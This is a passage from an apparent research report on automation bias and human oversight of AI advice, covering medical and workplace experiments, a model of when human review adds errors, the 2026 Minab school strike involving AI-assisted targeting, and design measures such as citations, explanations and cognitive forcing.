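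The benefits were clearer. After adjustment, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when they could see the AI's advice and 62% when they could not. Across all consultations, seeing the advice raised agreement with correct suggestions from 39% to 52% and with wrong ones from 16% to 21%. One researcher is affiliated with the tool's maker, but the three doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which came from assisted consultations.

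A much larger experiment, which included conditions without AI, gives stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, how worried they were that each patient was heading for an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. These percentages are changes in how well the ratings separated patients in danger from the rest, so a fall of 100% does not mean every decision was wrong.

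The participants could see the vital signs and laboratory results throughout. In some conditions the screen also highlighted data relevant to the patient's state, which sometimes contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and when it was present the highlights made little difference. Following an indicator despite contrary evidence on the same screen is close to what Skitka observed, although most of these participants were also students.

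### Evidence from outside medicine

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on reviewing AI output in a workplace task, reported in *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online work platform and asked them to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The right figure was in the table, so anyone who looked carefully could catch a mistake.

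Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The extra work made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. In many real systems, rejecting the AI's advice also takes more work than accepting it. The doctor prescribing the blood thinner can accept the assistant's dose with one click, but to reject it she has to work out another dose and enter it.

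Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. Raees and Papangelis, however, cite a finding that higher rewards reduce over-reliance. A small bonus may not change much if people do not realise they are checking badly.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security task, identifying aircraft, in which some received advice from an AI and some from a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew most. Beck and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that knowledge of AI and the difficulty of the task help determine whether people show aversion or automation bias. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results provide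 little direct evidence about trained officers. They do suggest that a short introduction to AI could make users trust it more.

### Expertise and attitudes

Experts generally rely on AI less. Rosbach's study grouped pathologists into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and each more experienced band gave less weight to the AI's estimate. Küper and colleagues also found that more experienced dermatologists relied on AI less, though the effect was very small. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that trainees and non-specialists may gain more from AI but also accept its advice less critically.

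Relying less on AI helps only if people reject mainly the wrong advice. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment seem to have done this. They did as well as less experienced radiologists when the AI's suggestion was right, and more than twice as well as the least experienced when it was wrong. The dermatologists with more experience relied less on both right and wrong advice, and those with more than five years in the field gained no more accuracy from the AI than the others did.

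Knowledge of the particular problem may matter more than seniority. General practitioners who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice about skin lesions. The physicians in Vinas's experiment had an average of more than ten years' experience, but none with the invented disease, and they followed the labels much as the public had. This is a concern for tools like OpenEvidence because doctors often consult them on questions outside their own field.

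Weaker doctors also have more to gain. In the Madrid consultations, AI raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points among the doctors who did worst without it, and made no clear difference to those who did best. It helped most on the hardest cases and lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the easiest. Chance exaggerates these contrasts because the researchers ranked doctors and cases by their results without AI. A doctor who was unlucky in the unassisted consultations would seem to improve with even a useless tool.

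Attitudes to AI may matter as much as expertise. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic, and that sceptics caught more errors. They had measured attitudes a week earlier, in a survey that appeared unrelated, so the task could not have influenced the answers. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed more of its advice, both good and bad, but trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice. Vinas and colleagues found no significant effect of attitudes on treatment decisions, in a much smaller sample that answered the attitude questions afterwards. These results suggest that a hospital could not reliably pick good reviewers with a questionnaire.

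### Time pressure

Experiments give only limited support to the FDA's view that urgency increases automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI led them to abandon a correct estimate equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each.

Participants did move further toward the advice under time pressure. Their average weight on it rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase. The wrong estimates they adopted were also further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. That difference could easily be chance, because each group had only 19 cases and the spread was wide. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting. Some earlier studies found more reliance on automation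 under time pressure, and others found less.

Other experiments cannot show whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues limited one of their two groups to 45 seconds per case, but that group also saw different cases, so either the time limit or the cases could explain any difference between the groups. People do follow wrong advice without being rushed, as Qazi's physicians did with more than 12 minutes per case.

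### Planted errors and simulated tools

Researchers who want to study mistakes need plenty of them, so most experiments contain far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Share wrong | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 30% | Graded 20% to 46% of images correctly, depending on experience |
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o with inserted errors | 50% | First diagnosis right in roughly 62% of cases |
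| Choudhury and colleagues | Prepared language-model text | 52% | Accepted 50% |
| Küper and colleagues | Simulated AI | 21% | Gave up 14% of right first answers |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Working product | 36% | Matched 57% when shown, 40% when hidden |

The rows cannot be ranked because the last column mixes different measures. A hospital also cannot apply the rates directly to a more accurate tool. If the nurses' catch rate of 50% and false rejection rate of 16% held for a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would accept 25 wrong recommendations and reject about 150 correct ones in every 1,000 cases. The rejections would not necessarily do more harm, even though there would be far more of them.

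The rates probably would not hold where errors are rarer. People who meet an error in half the cases have reason to be on guard, particularly if someone tells them the result each time, as Choudhury and colleagues did. A doctor whose assistant has been right for weeks has less reason to check, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that rare errors are harder to catch. Experiments with frequent AI errors may therefore underestimate how often people accept a wrong recommendation when errors are rare.

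Planted errors also differ in kind from real ones. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category to make the errors plausible. Küper and colleagues randomly chose which cases the AI would get wrong, whereas a real system tends to fail on cases that are hard for people too, as the Madrid consultations suggest. When it does, reviewers will catch a smaller share of its errors than of randomly planted ones, but they would also have made more of those errors without the AI.

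Trials in routine care avoid these artificial conditions. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with 105,934 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Any automation bias among the radiologists did not cancel out the benefit of that tool. But the trial compared whole screening programmes, so it cannot show how often a radiologist missed a cancer because the AI had rated the image as low risk.

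## Human in the loop: a person approves each decision

The argument for having a person approve every decision is simple. The AI will sometimes be wrong, but a competent person will look at every output and stop the bad ones. That conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. The reviewer has evidence about the case that does not come from the AI.
2. The reviewer has enough time to examine that evidence.
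3. The reviewer can recognise the error on looking.
4. The reviewer is free to reject the advice, and willing to.
5. The reviewer and the AI tend to make their mistakes on different cases.

The doctor prescribing the blood thinner has independent evidence if she opens the patient's record, but not if she reads only the assistant's summary of it. If she would have made the same mistake as the assistant, she will take the assistant's agreement as confirmation.

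The reviewer catches an error only if all five conditions hold. If each condition held independently for 90% of the AI's errors, all five would hold for only 59% of them, and the reviewer would miss the other 41%.

Reviewers do catch errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and many users who have spotted factual mistakes by ChatGPT. But in the writers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

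### Recognising a failing AI

An experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (November 2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, comes close to isolating the ability to recognise errors. In it, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They could check the advice against each recording, which they could replay as often as they liked.

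The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its labels to become steadily less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's mistakes in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
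|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81%, lower than the AI alone |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Higher than the AI alone, lower than people unaided |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Higher than the AI alone, lower than people unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58%, higher than the AI alone, lower than people unaided |

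In the first block, human review nearly doubled the number of errors, from one recording in ten for the AI alone to almost two in ten for participants. Even if every participant accepted the AI's one mistake, they must also have rejected about 10% of its correct labels. In the last block, every AI label was wrong, so participants' accuracy equals their catch rate. They accepted 42% of the labels.

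Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned it, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. Participants got no feedback on their answers, but on average they disagreed with the AI about nearly six of the last ten recordings. That is very hard to reconcile with the AI being 96% accurate, unless the listener is wrong. Many participants seem to have doubted their own judgement. Among those who classified each sound before seeing the AI's label, confidence in that first answer fell over the experiment, although its accuracy did not decline significantly.

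Half the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's label, a form of cognitive forcing meant to keep the label from influencing their judgement. It brought no benefit. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for participants who saw the label first. The two groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, but with 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block alone could be chance, so it would be rash to conclude that judging first does harm.

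Schlicker and colleagues call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still practising under supervision, and only 11 were experienced physicians. They found that experience made no difference, though 11 people are too few to rule out a difference. A real system is also unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would be harder to notice. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient as well as listen to a recording, which would make single errors easier to catch.

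A doctor sees one case at a time, which makes a falling success rate hard to detect. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, may be better placed to notice a malfunction.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. Either the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. In their study, participants with a good AI did no better than the AI alone, and participants with a bad AI did worse than people working without it.

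The first standard is hard to meet in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains. In one experiment described in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024), AI alone detected fake reviews with 73% accuracy, and the results were worse when people made the final decision.

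A person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the unaided person, so this result does not mean that the combination did worse than either alone, as some retellings claim. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers could see afterwards whether the person or the AI did better in each experiment, while a hospital choosing a tool may not know in advance.

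According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, combinations of people and AI were more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperform the AI. This is less reassuring now than in 2024, because the experiments predate today's models, which outperform people on many more tasks. People will therefore more often be required to approve decisions that the AI makes better than they do. But the average covers many arrangements and many kinds of participant, so it can't be used to predict what a particular specialist will add to a particular tool.

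*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a later re-examination of these studies, is more hopeful. It argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn to work with an AI, including from feedback. It also notes that a person and an AI together reliably outperform either alone when they judge independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. If a doctor overestimates a patient's risk of stroke and an AI underestimates it, the average of their estimates will be closer to the truth than at least one of them, and often closer than both.

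When approving a decision, the reviewer usually sees the advice before forming a view, so their judgement is no longer independent of it. The reviewer also has to accept or reject the advice instead of averaging it with their own judgement.

Even a reviewer who judges independently of the AI can miss its errors if both find the same cases hard. In the Madrid consultations with virtual patients, doctors who could not see the AI's suggestions still arrived at its wrong diagnosis in 40% of the cases where it was wrong. A reviewer who judged as they did would have had no reason to object in those cases, and so could be expected to catch at most about 60% of the AI's errors.

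### Willingness to override

Reviewers may also see what is wrong with the advice and still approve it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested this with discriminatory advice. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

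The team first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep money someone had lent them. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, so it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

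Each professional then chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the two versions. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so professionals could see a woman losing points for being a woman and didn't have to detect a hidden error.

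The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were generally averse to the AI's advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. The AI's influence on any one choice was small, but it was consistently in one direction, which was enough to change who got the jobs and loans.

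The result is harder to interpret because the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. For most of them, the most profitable strategy was to follow the AI every time, whichever version they had. The generic version was also more accurate, at about 92% compared with 85%, though the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants. Someone who accepted its advice may have understood the warning and preferred the money. The incentives therefore weaken the experiment as evidence that people cannot spot discrimination, but they may make it more realistic, since employers and banks also reward results.

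Interviews with 13 of the professionals were consistent with this. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a whole profession, but their attitude would make an approval requirement ineffective whenever the AI's error suits the organisation.

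An override does not always correct an error, either. Some of the professionals rejected the fair AI's advice in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the study, concludes that human and algorithmic biases can "intersect rather than cancel each other out".

### When review adds errors

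Whether approval makes decisions better overall depends on how many mistakes the reviewer repairs and how many the reviewer introduces. Four quantities determine this:

- e, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- c, the catch rate
- f, the false rejection rate
- h, how often the reviewer's own decision is wrong after rejecting the AI's output

An AI mistake survives if the reviewer accepts it, or rejects it and makes another mistake instead. A correct output becomes a mistake if the reviewer rejects it and then gets the answer wrong. Adding these together gives:

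final error rate = e × [(1 − c) + c × h] + (1 − e) × f × h

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs, rejects 5% of correct ones, and is wrong in 30% of the cases where they overrule the AI. The table applies these rates to 1,000 decisions.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without review | 100 | 20 |
| AI mistakes that the reviewer accepts | 40 | 8 |
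| AI mistakes that the reviewer replaces with another mistake | 18 | 3.6 |
| Correct outputs that the reviewer turns into mistakes | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Mistakes after review | 71.5 (7.15%) | 26.3 (2.63%) |

The same reviewer cuts the weaker AI's errors by more than a quarter but increases the better AI's errors by nearly a third, because the better AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. This reviewer breaks even, adding as many errors as they remove, when the AI's error rate is about 3.4%. Choudhury and colleagues measured a catch rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 16%, mostly among nurses. A reviewer with those rates would break even at an AI error rate of about 12%, if they too were wrong in 30% of the cases where they overruled the AI.

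Using a single value for h is a simplification. Someone who rejects a correct output has probably misunderstood the case, and is more likely than usual to choose badly. Yes-or-no decisions are the extreme example, because rejecting the output means choosing the opposite answer, so rejecting a correct output always produces an error. The final error rate is then e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f. With the same catch rate and false rejection rate, review would lower an error rate of 10% to 8.5%, but raise one of 2% to 5.7%. Classifying heart sounds was a yes-or-no decision, which helps explain why participants made the results so much worse in the first block.

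The rates may also change as the AI improves. Reviewers who rarely meet an error may look less carefully. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 30% at an AI error rate of 2%, the final error rate in the first example would rise from 2.63% to 3.05%. But reviewers who come to trust the system may also reject fewer of its correct outputs. If they still caught 60% of errors and cut false rejections from 5% to 1%, the final error rate would be 1.45%, and review would again reduce errors. A reviewer of a very accurate system does the most good by intervening rarely and only with strong evidence.

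The calculation's largest omission is severity. When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer corrects 8.4 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and introduces 14.7. Review would still reduce total harm if the corrected mistakes were, on average, more than 1.75 times as serious as the new ones. That is plausible for some tasks. A doctor is more likely to notice a tenfold overdose than a slightly low dose, and if she wrongly rejects a correct dose, she may well choose one close to it. It is less plausible for mistakes that are dangerous because they look ordinary, such as a surgical summary that names the wrong side of the body.

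The calculation also assumes that the AI's error rate is constant, but systems sometimes malfunction. Suppose the AI is normally wrong in 2% of cases but is wrong in every case during a malfunction. With the rates in the first example, the reviewer raises the error rate by 0.63 percentage points on normal days and lowers it by 42 points during a malfunction. Review would then reduce errors overall if the system malfunctioned more than about 1.5% of the time, or five to six days a year. An organisation that could detect malfunctions in some other way and switch the system off would not need to review every case for this reason.

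The formula also omits delay, the reviewer's working hours, and any problem the AI never raised, since the reviewer then has no output to reject. Some people want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone answerable for the decision.

### Time and evidence in the Iran war

People have to approve decisions fastest in war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They had help from the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform built by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.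 It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated plans for the attack. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

The pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours is not enough on its own to conclude that the reviewers lacked time. It averages one target every 86 seconds, but a hundred reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have had 2.4 hours for each. Officials had also been developing possible targets in Iran for years.

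Other reports suggest that operators had little time to review targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing *The Washington Post*, describes large amounts of intelligence for each target, some of it several years old, and hundreds of new locations added to the lists in the weeks before the attack. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

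On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Just Security, which publishes legal and policy analysis, reports that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate among the countries in the conflict. It also says a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and attributed the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

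The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, because the military's systems did not exchange the information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises this account from a *Los Angeles Times* report.

Press accounts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that US officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed a human error common in wartime. Later reports give AI a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. O'Connor notes that several outlets, citing US officials, blame a mixture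 of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed.

Reports also disagree about the role of Anthropic's language model Claude, which the military used with Maven. *The Decoder* reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *The New York Times* reported that it helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

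The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but it had not released them by 26 November, O'Connor writes. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. Democrats in Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*. In July, lawmakers called for the results, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding it back until after the 3 November elections, according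 to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

Retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. If he is right, the strike met the formal requirement of a human in the loop, but the safeguard still failed.

Lack of time may not be the main reason the reviewers missed the mistake. According to Semafor, reviewers with out-of-date files could hardly have been expected to question the site's military status. If Maven's recommendation and the reviewers' files both rested on the same old classification, the reviewers had no independent evidence. They could have studied the file for a day and reached the same conclusion, and their approval would have increased confidence in the recommendation even though they had learned nothing new about the site. The AI could also have made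 the mistake without hallucinating, by accurately reporting a record that was years out of date.

Better evidence existed. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Military experts cited by Semafor say that spotting the change would have required comparing current and older images, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Such comparisons take time, so a faster pace makes them less likely. This makes it hard to separate the effect of limited time from the effect of not checking independent evidence in this case.

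People choosing targets more slowly, without AI, have made the same kind of mistake. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI can speed up that type of error if it simply copies existing military tasks.

The most important facts for judging the reviewers are how long they had and whether they could have opened the 2019 note or obtained a comparison of the images. The Pentagon's report may contain both. If the reviewers could have checked this evidence but relied on the recommendation instead, Minab is a case of automation bias with very serious consequences. If they could not have checked it, more care at the moment of approval would not have saved the school.

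## Ways to help a reviewer catch errors

Reviewers often have evidence that would expose bad advice but do not look at it, partly because looking takes effort. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 5% of cases, and a two-minute look at the patient's record always reveals the error. A doctor who checked every case would spend 40 minutes for each error she found. If one click opened the record at the right line and the check took 15 seconds, she would spend five minutes per error. If the assistant improved until it was wrong in only 1% of cases, the two-minute check would take more than three hours per error.

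Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh whether checking advice is worth the effort, often without realising it. On their account, people check advice when checking is much easier than doing the task themselves and a mistake would have consequences for them. Otherwise they tend to accept it. A systematic review of clinical decision support, cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), also identifies the effort needed to check advice as an influence on automation bias.

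Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. People recruited online had to pick the real exit out of four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits.
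- Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following them took too much work.
- When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit.
- People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

Beck and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of a bonus on people checking emissions figures.

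A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because anyone who follows it learns for certain whether the exit is right. An assistant's reasons for a dose don't offer that proof, because they can be logical and still rest on a kidney test that does not exist. The colour change is even further from real decision support, since a system that could detect where its own reasoning failed could usually correct the answer. The experiments are good evidence that people use checks that are easy and conclusive, but designers still have to find such checks for real decisions.

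The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for each of the common measures:

| Measure | What it changes | When it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The effort of finding the evidence | The source settles the question, and the reader can see that quickly |
| Explanations | The effort of following the AI's reasoning | A mistake is easier to spot in the explanation than in the case itself |
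| Judging first, and other friction | The ease of accepting without thinking | The person can do the task well unaided |
| Confidence signals | Which cases people check | The signal differs between right and wrong advice |
| Training | What people know to look for | It makes the system's actual errors easier to recognise |

A measure can also fail by making reviewers distrust the AI's correct answers. When an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, it gives nine right answers for every wrong one. In yes-or-no decisions, a measure that raises the catch rate by nine percentage points therefore does not improve overall accuracy if it also raises the false rejection rate by one point.

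### Citations

Citations mainly guard against unsupported recommendations and invented claims about guidelines. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors use citations from CORA, a retrieval-augmented system the team built to answer dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, then kept or changed their own.

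Checking was about as easy as it could be made. Each question came with at most five passages, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which either the doctor or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

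| Doctor's view of the citations | CORA right, doctor wrong: switched to CORA's answer | CORA wrong, doctor right: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors resisted nearly all of CORA's wrong advice when no passage seemed to support it, but gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when at least one passage did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven even if the passage lacks the evidence to prove it.

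The right-hand column rests on only 48 decisions, and the true rate behind the 8 of 23 could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomise which answers had supportive citations. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its passages generously, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations, the answers themselves or a second look at the question.

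The doctors' deference was reasonable, because apparent support from a citation was a useful signal of accuracy. In the 144 disagreements where a citation seemed supportive and one side was right, CORA was right 121 times. Had the doctors always switched to CORA's answer, they would have ended up with 121 right answers instead of 101. But a convincing citation also makes a wrong answer much harder to resist.

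Other evidence on citations is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources made people more likely to rely on right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. But Chanda and colleagues cite a study of non-experts in which citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random.

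Chanda and colleagues propose that systems warn the user when a search has found little, and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. The second label would be valuable because models often cite relevant pages that do not support their claims, but the software producing it would make mistakes of its own. For facts about the patient, a simpler design that links every test result in the assistant's advice to its entry in the record may help more. An invented kidney test would have no entry to link to, and the doctor could notice that in seconds. She would still have to check the guideline separately.

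### Explanations

Explanations are meant to expose unsupported recommendations by letting the reader find the faulty step. Jabbour and colleagues gave an early warning that they might not in a 2023 randomised experiment using written cases of hospital patients. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this experiment, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Visual explanations typically mark the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. A clinician can use them to see that the model relied on the wrong area, but not to tell whether it interpreted the right area correctly.

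Later studies disagree on whether explanations help. Jackson and colleagues could compare performance with and without explanations in 13 medical studies. Five found an improvement, six (including Jabbour's) found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations of the decision about a particular patient worked better than general descriptions of the model. Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which heatmaps, a common kind of visual explanation, made radiologists defer more quickly to both right and wrong diagnoses.

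Written explanations from language models look more promising at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each.

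Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them judge whether GPT-4 was right. Their own figures on who followed what make that doubtful:

| Format | Average length | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
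|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five (first item) | 209 words | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. They seem to have done better with the reasoning mainly because the advice was right slightly more often and they accepted a larger share of the correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this excluded the cases where it might have mattered most. A separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether the advice was right, did find a significant benefit.

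Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning behind it contained mistakes and 91% of the time when it did not, so few of them can have been checking the diagnosis against the reasoning. This is as one would expect from the maze experiments, because step-by-step prose resembles the written directions, which people have to check against the maze one move at a time. Step-by-step prose also takes about half a minute longer to read than a plain diagnosis.

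Lists of five options did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems to people to cover every possibility, so they stop looking for others. However, GPT-4 was wrong on four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the cases it got wrong were not always the same, so some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the lists.

### Friction and the order of advice

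Cognitive forcing targets automation bias directly by making people think before they accept advice, without giving them new evidence. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. AI systems can make users wait for the advice, record their own answer first, or say why the advice might be wrong.

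In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had people estimate the nutritional content of meals from photographs, and found that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also reduced reliance on right advice, so at least part of the effect was general caution. Forcing was most helpful for people who enjoy demanding thinking (a trait called need for cognition). People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for any hospital that wants its staff to keep using them.

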